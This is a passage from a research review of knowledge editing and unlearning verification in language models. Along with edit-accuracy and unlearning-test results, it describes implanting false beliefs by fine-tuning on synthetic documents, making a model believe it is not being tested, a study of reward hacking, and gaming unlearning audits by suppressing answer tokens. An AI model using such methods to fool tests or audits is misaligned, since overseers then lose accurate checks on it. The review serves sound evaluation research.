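| Other names | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
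| Other correct answers | Who is Prince's sibling besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Unrelated facts | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits after which the model gave the new answer when asked directly, and only test questions it could handle before the edit. Even so, average accuracy across models was only 38 to 66 per cent. Questions that used another name for the subject were easy. Questions about the logical consequences of an edit were much harder, especially for popular subjects, about which a model has learned many other facts. GPT-J edited with ROME answered 53.8 per cent of these questions correctly for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones.

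The models could often do the necessary reasoning. Cohen and colleagues also left the parameters unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On random facts, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 82.5 per cent this way, compared with 48.7 per cent after ROME. When ROME failed on this model, the old answer came back in only about a fifth of the cases they examined. In the rest, the model said something like "unknown" or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, so the edits had disturbed related facts without making them consistent with the new one.

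Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, test consequences with questions that take two to four steps. If an edit changes the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty. These are the results for GPT-J, in per cent:

| Method | New facts recalled | Multi-step questions | The same, with written reasoning |
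|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

MEND trains a second network to produce the parameter changes, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. The unedited model could recall every fact needed for these questions but answered only 40.5 per cent of them correctly, so that is the baseline for the scores after editing. After ROME, it could recall all the necessary facts for 84.6 per cent of the questions but answered only 7.4 per cent correctly. Accuracy improved when the model wrote out the steps, but it was still only half of what it had been with the old facts.

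### Scoring the answer a user would get

Even the direct question is harder for an edited model to answer than the usual scores suggest. Many editing studies use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding part of the answer at every step. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared this with letting the model write its own answer and having another model grade it. The edits added the right answers to real questions that the models had got wrong.

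Across three models and six editing methods, average success fell from 95.6 per cent under the usual scoring to 38.9 per cent. For Llama-2-7b-chat alone, it fell to 38.5 per cent, the figure the paper highlights. Harder questions weren't the main reason, since success on CounterFact, the test set of Meng and colleagues, also fell from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent. But two methods, GRACE and WISE, did very badly and lowered the average a lot, while ROME succeeded on 58.5 per cent of the questions for Llama-2-7b-chat.

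To find the cause of the drop, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the scoring at a time. Their results for Llama-3-8b can be put in order, with each row keeping the changes above it (in per cent):

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| A model grades the answer, instead of counting matching tokens | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
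| The model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

Removing teacher forcing lowered the scores by 8 to 25 percentage points. The last change had a larger effect for all three methods. Until then, the researchers had cut off each answer at the length of the correct one, which hid whatever the model wrote next. Teacher forcing also fixes the length, so the two problems usually occur together, but supplying the correct preceding tokens explains less than a third of the total drop here. (The size of each step could differ in another order.)

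An edit can store a fact and still count as a failure in the last row. When asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" again and again. The repetition makes this a bad answer, but the name is clearly in the parameters. The 38.5 per cent is therefore a better estimate of how often an edit produces a usable answer than of how often it stores the fact.

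Results were far worse when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another. Average success was about 9 per cent, and ROME, which Meng and colleagues designed for single edits, almost never succeeded.

### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, come closest to testing directly what a raised probability is worth. They used three newer methods to edit 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B and measured

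margin = ln P(new answer) − ln P(old answer)

They then showed the model both answers and told it to choose one from memory. The last two columns are in per cent:

| Method | Margin | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.40 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 8.17 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 2.95 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

If the logarithms are natural, RLEdit's margin means that the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one. Yet the edited model chose the new answer only 41.9 per cent of the time, 8 percentage points more than before the edit. In one example, an edited model wrote that Superman belongs to the "DC Universe" but chose "New Gods" when it was given both options.

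Gu and colleagues conclude that such edits change what a model writes without changing what it believes. The edits may instead have made the model worse at multiple-choice questions in general, or seeing the old answer may have made the model more likely to repeat it. The result matters in either case, because a user's prompt might also mention the old answer.

AlphaEdit did well on both tests, so some edits do more than raise a probability in one sentence. But it also changed the probabilities of unrelated answers the most, and its edits were hard to reverse. When Gu and colleagues replaced the 1,000 new answers with false ones and then edited the originals back in, the model chose the originals only 56.8 per cent of the time, down from 79.4 per cent.

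### Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents

Another way to change a fact is to fine-tune a model on many documents that assume the new fact is true. False documents about biology didn't work as O'Brien and colleagues had hoped, but Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had more success with other kinds of fact. One of their false facts was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They had a language model describe a world where this is true and write articles, textbook passages and other documents from that world. Then they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and as many ordinary web pages. They repeated this for 24 false facts and compared the results with AlphaEdit and with a persuasive prompt.

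They judge the depth of a belief by three criteria:

- **Generality.** The model should use the fact in related tasks. For the cakes, they asked for the code of a smart oven, for safety rules in a commercial bakery, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** The belief should survive a challenge. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns.
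- **Internal representation.** Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements should classify the implanted fact as true.

Models trained on the documents usually passed all three kinds of test. Prompted models also used the false fact in related tasks, but often gave it up when challenged. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because it edits single statements, so the researchers had to split each description into short claims. Variety in the documents mattered, as it did for the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li invented. Longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the beliefs.

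The method often failed for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text about it. Someone who tested the model only on physics problems would have thought the belief was deep.

A stricter test with probes also found differences. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and trained probes to tell true from false, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false and missed only the most plausible ones, such as false news from after the model's original training data ended. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods, since the probes may have been responding to the documents' unusual style. Passing the easier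 probe test isn't conclusive either, because training on false facts makes true and false statements harder to separate in general, according to *What happens when you train models on false facts*.

Another weakness of the tests of generality is that the documents may have taught the model some of the answers directly, because the description of each false world included some consequences of the fact. That would be less of a problem for distant consequences, such as the effect of the gravity law on the chances of finding planets around other stars.

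Later work has found more limits. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training task to get a high score) as helpful to developers. This belief was meant to keep the model from misbehaving in other ways once it learned to exploit such flaws, but the documents did not prevent that misbehavior.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe false facts without a separate training run for each. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt each time, and then put new facts in that part. They counted a response as showing belief if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the rate of such responses rose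 from 9 per cent before training to 86 per cent after training on 10,000 facts. But when users pushed back, these beliefs were weaker than those from training on a single fact.

Rewarding the model for not mentioning the source raised the rate further on some tests. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this reward makes the rate less trustworthy, because the model may have learned only to hide the source. They therefore also looked for words like "false" and "wrong" in the model's activations, and found few signs that the model treated the facts in the prompt as false. Efficacy has the same problem as the rate, since an editing method that directly raises the probability of the new answer will do well on it whatever else has changed.

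### Whether a narrow edit is enough

A shop that changes its refund period may only need its chatbot to state the new number of days. Most tests of an edit's consequences are irrelevant to such a user. For example, one MQuAKE question makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E*, moves the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing, and asks where the creator's employer is based. The shop has no reason to reject its edit because the model fails that question. Some tests also have no obvious right answer. Slocum and colleagues ask whether an inverse cube law of gravity would change the length of the year, or whether something else would keep it the same.

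This is a good reply to the hardest tests of consequences, but not to the rest of the evidence. A user who updates a model's answer about who is Prime Minister will expect its answer about the Prime Minister's spouse to change too. Yang and colleagues asked about the edited fact itself, which is the least any user would want changed, and the models often failed to give a usable answer. If an edit is only meant to change what a chatbot says, putting the fact in the prompt may work better. A narrow edit is not enough for safety uses, such as making a model believe that no one is testing it, because the model has to act on the belief in situations the developer didn't anticipate.

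Narrow edits can also cause damage that the usual scores miss. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested how it chose between its own answer and a retrieved document on facts that no edit had touched. Among the quarter of choices where the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 per cent. With the gentlest editing method, the model's score on a general-knowledge exam stayed the same, but its preferences varied 36 per cent less from fact to fact. It had therefore become worse at telling which documents to believe.

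## Verifying that knowledge has been unlearned

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer contains certain information. People can ask companies to delete their personal data under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and developers may want to remove hazardous knowledge. Developers must plan ahead to filter the training text or confine a subject to parameters they can later remove. Most unlearning methods start from a finished model, and someone then has to check whether the information is gone.

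### The model that never saw the data

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, define the ideal by comparison with retraining. Write D for the training data, F for the forget set, and A(D) for the distribution of models that training on D can produce. A method U achieves exact unlearning if

U(model, F) ~ A(D without F)

The definition of unlearning requires the resulting models to be indistinguishable from models trained from scratch without the forget set. It compares distributions of models because training is partly random, so two retrainings on the same data give slightly different models.

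Retraining a large model for every deletion request would take far too much compute. Dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions also meets the definition, and a deletion then requires retraining only one of the models. Methods that adjust a single finished model can only approximate the definition.

Ideally, an unlearned model's loss on a fact should match that of a model that never saw the fact. A model that has never read about an author may still assign some probability to the author's father being a florist, so its loss on "florist" is finite. Pushing the loss far above that level makes the unlearned model less like one that never saw the fact.

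### Forget-set loss and the truth ratio

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse and raises the loss on the forget set. Developers usually add a term that protects everything else, so that they minimise

loss on retained text − loss on the forget set

Checking whether the forget-set loss passes some threshold would mostly show that the optimisation worked, like the efficacy score in knowledge editing. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that methods of this kind assume a model's output probabilities on test questions are enough to show what it still knows.

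*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning by comparison with a model trained without the data to be forgotten. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned one model on all the authors and another, the retain model, on all except the 2, 10 or 20 to be forgotten. An unlearning method starts from the first model and should produce something like the second.

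One of their measures is the probability of the answer a to the question q, adjusted for its length:

P(a | q)^(1/|a|)

where |a| is the number of tokens. This equals e^(−loss), so it carries the same information as the average loss on the answer. Maini and colleagues don't use it to judge forgetting, because even two retain models trained with different random seeds can give the same answer different probabilities. They use the truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with a rewording ã of the right one:

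truth ratio = average of P(â | q)^(1/|â|) over five wrong answers â, divided by P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

For example, the right answer might be that Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is historical fiction, and a wrong one that it is romance. They reword the right answer because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the original sentence. The following invented numbers show what the ratio adds to the loss:

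| Model | Right answer | Average wrong answer | Loss on right answer | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| After unlearning | 0.06 | 0.012 | 2.81 | 0.2 |
| Retain model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.0 |

The unlearned model has a higher loss than the retain model, so it would pass any reasonable loss threshold. But it still gives five-to-one odds on the right answer, the same as before unlearning.

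Maini and colleagues calculate the truth ratio for every question in the forget set and use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare its distribution in the unlearned model and the retain model. They call the p-value the forget quality. A high value means that the test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that the models are alike, especially on the smallest forget set, which has only 40 questions about two authors. Even so, none of their four methods reached the usual threshold of 0.05 on that set. On the larger sets, the models with high forget quality had become useless for other questions.

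The choice of reference answer can also change the result. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove knowledge of two authors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With reworded answers as the reference, the base-10 logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, which is still a clear failure but looks like a large improvement. Yet the model could repeat answers from the forget set word for word, including that one author's parents were a florist and a game developer. When the researchers used the original answers as the reference instead, the logarithm fell to −31.05.

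They propose a measure without reference answers. They sample 100 answers to each question from both models and compare the probabilities that the two models give them. Write u for the unlearned model and r for the retain model:

distance = average of ln(r/u) over r's answers + average of ln(u/r) over u's answers

The distance between the unlearned model and the retain model is zero if they behave identically. Many of the tested methods left the model further from the retain model than it had been before unlearning. A greater distance doesn't always mean the model reveals more. For example, a model that refuses every question about an author is far from a retain model that invents answers, even though the refusals reveal nothing about the author.

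### Old facts in new wordings

Raising the loss on given sentences makes their words less probable in those contexts. The objective doesn't include other sentences that state the same fact, so a model can satisfy it and still complete a rewording correctly. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured how common this is.

They took nine small models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and taught each one four invented facts to forget later and four to keep. If there were no facts to keep, a developer could unlearn perfectly by restoring the copy saved before training. They also trained a reference model on the same text without the four facts to forget. They repeated this five times for each model, for 45 cases in total.

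They then applied five unlearning methods with various settings, which produced 820 candidate models. Three of the methods train on particular sentences: gradient ascent; negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the answers to be forgotten as examples of what not to write; and a method that trains the model to predict the facts as it did before it learned them. The other two change the parameters more directly. One subtracts the change that learning the facts caused, and the other switches off selected connections.

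Researchers often judge such candidates by how closely they match a retrained model on the sentences used in training. Yang and Yeung took the candidates that looked adequate by this standard and tested them on new wordings of the facts they were meant to forget. Their loss was on average 2.82 nats (95 per cent confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16) below the level for facts a model had never learned, a factor of about 17 in probability. The candidates therefore still had the facts, even though they matched the retrained model on the training sentences.

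To test each candidate without the reference model, Yang and Yeung calculated for every fact

Δ = loss under the candidate − loss under the model before it learned any of the facts

They did this for the four facts to be forgotten and for 16 invented facts that no model had seen, always in new wordings. A candidate that has forgotten the four facts should have similar values for both groups, so clearly lower values for those four mean it has kept something. With only four unseen facts, even the most extreme ranking would occur by chance once in 70 times, which is too often to exclude anything when testing up to 20 candidates at once. With 16, it would occur once in 4,845 times.

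This test excluded 498 of the 820 candidates, including 77 to 87 per cent of those from methods that train on particular sentences. Methods that work on parameters removed a fact in all its wordings more often, but they damaged the facts the model was supposed to keep.

Yang and Yeung added two more criteria. A candidate's loss on the retained facts had to be at most 0.5 nats. After the candidate relearned the forgotten facts, its loss on the retained facts and on ordinary text also had to return to within 0.5 nats of the model's loss before unlearning. Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all three criteria.

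That number is weak evidence about the methods, because the thresholds were too strict for how well these models learn. The reference model met all three criteria in only 1 of 45 cases. Even before unlearning, when the model had learned the facts to keep and lost none of them, its loss on them was low enough in only 4 cases.

Yang and Yeung therefore set new thresholds based on how much retrained models differ from one another. They retrained the reference three times for one model in each family and compared the losses on individual facts. The 90th percentile of the differences ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families, with a median of 0.93. A gap of half a nat between an unlearned model and a retrained one is therefore very weak evidence about whether unlearning worked. With the new thresholds, 38 candidates passed, but 29 of them came from the family with the noisiest retraining.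 When they applied the strictest family's threshold to all the models, only 4 passed.

The models in this study were small and each had only four facts to forget, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. The comparison between familiar and new wordings is more reliable because it uses the same candidates and facts.

### Reversed and multi-step questions

A reworded question still asks for the fact directly. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) also test reversed and indirect questions about real events. For the fact that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, they ask how many seconds it took, which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and how long into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. They write 15 versions of each question and count a fact as known if any version reveals it.

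The table shows the percentage of 25 facts that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model still knew after unlearning. RMU, which Li and colleagues published with WMDP, disturbs the model's activations on text about the subject. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with the term that protects retained text.

| Method | Direct questions | Direct or indirect | Reversed | Any question | Any question, with broader training data |
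|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 12 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

RMU looks almost as good as gradient difference when tested only on direct questions. The last column shows the results after Peleg and colleagues added reversed questions and more varied wordings to the unlearning data. NPO worked much better with this data, so some of its earlier failure came from the data rather than the method.

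The reversed questions probably overestimate how much the models retained. A model can name Challenger as the shuttle that broke apart after liftoff without knowing that this happened 73 seconds into the flight. The indirect questions are better evidence because their answers are harder to guess.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, test six kinds of multi-step question. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. A chain question asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship. Other questions require eliminating alternatives, or reasoning backwards from the failure of a consequence. They define

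forget quality = 1 − accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before

Here are some results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. "Task vector" is the method that subtracts the change that learning caused.

| Question | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 72.0 | 71.9 | 59.0 |
| Chain | 82.8 | 60.6 | 63.5 |
| Backwards from a failed consequence | 88.6 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Elimination | 33.3 | 31.4 | 34.9 |

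Testing the task-vector method only with single-step and chain questions would have overestimated how much knowledge it removed. Qian and colleagues also applied three recovery methods that add no new facts. After one of these, the model that had undergone gradient-ascent unlearning could again answer 85.7 per cent of the single-step questions and 88.5 per cent of the multi-step questions that unlearning had made it fail.

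Their forget quality doesn't correct for guessing, however. If a question leaves three possible answers, a model that knows nothing will be right a third of the time. If accuracy before unlearning was 90 per cent, perfect unlearning would score only 63 per cent. Guessing could partly explain the low scores on elimination questions, which narrow down the candidates. A model could also guess "Europe" from the name Louis Joseph. Without a retrained model for comparison, it isn't possible to tell how many correct answers come from the fact that was supposed to be unlearned.

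### Forget sets that don't match what the model knows

All these tests assume that the forget set lists what the model has learned, but a person who asks for deletion can't see what that is. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies two mistakes that can result, which are leaving out facts that the model knows and including facts that it never learned.

They chose 20 invented authors from TOFU and taught a model ten facts about each. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to remove five of the ten. In another, they added five facts about each author that the model had never seen to the forget set. The table gives the length-adjusted probability of the right answers after 60 steps:

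| Forget set | Learned and listed | Learned but left out | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Learned facts only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Learned and never-learned facts | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

When the forget set contained only facts the model had learned, the facts left out about the same author became less probable, but hardly more so than facts about other authors. The method did some general damage but did not make the model forget the rest of what it knew about that author. Low probability on the facts in the forget set is therefore no evidence that the model has forgotten the others.

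Adding the never-learned facts barely improved forgetting and did much more damage elsewhere. Kim and colleagues explain this with gradients, which record how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Write g_F for the gradient on the forget set, g_R for the gradient on other facts, and η for the step size. One step of gradient ascent changes the loss on the other facts by about

η · (g_F · g_R)

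The gradient for facts the model had learned overlapped little with the gradient for other knowledge, so the unlearning step mostly affected those facts. When the model had never learned the facts, there was nothing specific to remove, and the overlap was large.

This kind of forget set also makes the average loss misleading. If the learned half has a loss of 0.1 nats and the never-learned half has a loss of 4, the average is 2.05 before any unlearning. A developer who checked only the average could conclude that the model had forgotten facts it still knows.

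Kim and colleagues address this by prompting the model for what it knows about the person and building the forget set from its consistent answers. This keeps most never-learned facts out of the forget set, but it also leaves out anything the model knows that no prompt elicits.

### Relearning some facts to see if others return

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from an exact definition of removal. Consider the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If a method has really removed the answer, the final parameters would have been no different, apart from chance, had the true answer been 1949. Write Y for the answer and U(θ) for the parameters after unlearning. Removal then means that

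I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount that the parameters reveal about the answer. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They split the forgotten facts into two groups, T and V. They retrain the unlearned model on T, then test it on V.

The facts must be independent, so that T gives no help in guessing V. Learning when one event happened shouldn't reveal when another did. If the unlearned model no longer contains the facts in V, retraining on T can't bring them back. If unlearning only made the model avoid a whole class of answers, retraining on T may undo this avoidance for V as well. Their measure is

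recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. They adjusted each method so that accuracy on other subjects fell by at most 5 per cent. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. Guessing among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, which keeps the rate above zero, but 88 per cent is far more than guessing would explain.

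The results were different for randomly generated birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but below 35 per cent after the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birthdays got up to 31.2 per cent right after the same retraining, so the other two methods may have left almost nothing to recover. Models also learn TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, so success on TOFU may overstate how well a method would remove facts learned in pretraining.

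To check that the experiment can detect hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model certain to contain them. They taught it birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Unlearning reduced its accuracy on the birthdays from 98 to 35 per cent, although the layers trained on them had not changed. Retraining on some of the birthdays then raised accuracy on the others to 83 per cent.

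Another kind of test measures how quickly a model relearns the forgotten facts. Relearning them faster than a model that never had them suggests that something remained. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports this comparison for speech models that had learned German and lost it. They relearned it in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models that had never heard German needed to learn it. Relearning speed also depends on the retraining text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten information returned much faster when the retraining text resembled the forgotten text in sentence structure than when it resembled the test questions.

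### When the test itself adds information

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that relearning tests can teach a model the knowledge they are meant to detect. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about the authors in TOFU. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it had no knowledge of these authors to recover. Its accuracy on other questions from the set still rose significantly, although it had never seen their answers. In a relearning test on these questions, that rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

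Deeb and Roger ruled out such a leak for the birthdays by testing the model that had never been taught them. No such model exists for facts from pretraining, so the reliability of the 88 per cent figure depends on how well they chose independent facts. They took some care, for example by removing related questions from WMDP. A leak would also have to be very large to restore nearly all the lost accuracy with three different methods.

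Feng and colleagues make a similar objection to prompts found by optimisation. Earlier researchers had used a 100-token prompt to raise an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55 per cent. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a prompt can hold about 1,500 bits. Naming the right one of four options takes 2 bits, so giving the right answers to 55 per cent of about 1,300 questions takes roughly 1,430 bits. The prompt could therefore, in principle, have contained those answers.

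But the earlier researchers had optimised the prompt on fewer than ten questions, which can't reveal the answers to the rest. Feng and colleagues' own experiment is more convincing. They optimised a prompt on a model that had memorised the test questions, then gave it to an ordinary copy of the same model. Accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. The prompt may have carried some answers across or encouraged a shortcut such as choosing the longest option, and neither would be a sign of hidden knowledge.

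The answer format mattered just as much. With an optimised prompt, an unlearned model got 53.9 per cent of the biology questions right when it chose a letter, but 26.3 per cent when it wrote the answer. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several formats and limiting how much information a test may add. Where possible, a more direct check is to run the same test on a control model that was never taught the facts, since any improvement in that model must come from the test.

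### Whether any test can certify absence

A test with a good control can prove that information remains in the model by recovering it, but a test that recovers nothing can't prove that nothing is left, just as failed elicitation can't. Deeb and Roger say their own test has this limit, because an unlearning method might pass it by hiding each fact in a different part of the model.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as absence. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) treats knowledge as erased if no prompt recovers it, even if light fine-tuning would. It classifies RMU and NPO as erasing knowledge by this standard, and its reading of the model's internal state falls to the level for unknown facts. But Deeb and Roger cite work in which carefully written prompts recovered information from RMU models on which probes had also failed. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information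 Decomposition* (2026) also looks inside the model, comparing activations before and after unlearning. Information about the forgotten data that appears in both sets of activations has survived unlearning, even if the model's answers don't show it. If the audit finds no such information, another method still might, just as another prompt might recover knowledge that the first did not.

A dishonest developer could also design a model to pass unlearning tests. Yang and Yeung took models that still had all the facts they were supposed to have forgotten and lowered the scores of the answer tokens by a fixed amount. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every test that used only the model's outputs. Relearning would have exposed these models because the facts were still there. Xue and colleagues add that a model can pass one verification method and fail another, so a company could publish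 only the favorable results.

Even an honest tester needs to know what loss to expect from a model without the facts. Yang and Yeung prove that a tester who doesn't have a model retrained without them can know this loss only if other observations determine it. They do for invented facts unrelated to anything else, but not when the retained text helps the model guess. On TOFU, the retrained model's loss on the forgotten answers was only about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with 8 for new questions that no model had seen. Yang and Yeung's test therefore excluded all 16 candidates in every repetition, including any that had forgotten as much as a retrained model would.

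A mathematical guarantee would make it unnecessary to try every prompt, because it limits how well any test could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. According to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), most methods with such guarantees require the loss to be convex, meaning it has a single valley as the parameters change. A language model's loss isn't convex. Audits can't provide the missing guarantee, though they can show that a claimed one is false.

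The remaining option is to rely on the training procedure instead of the finished model. A developer who retrains without the forget set knows that those documents had no influence on the new model. But *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that even retraining from scratch can't demonstrate unlearning to outsiders unless the system also produces evidence they can check. Retraining also doesn't guarantee that the model won't know a fact, since it may be able to work out a dangerous step in biology from the papers left in the training data.
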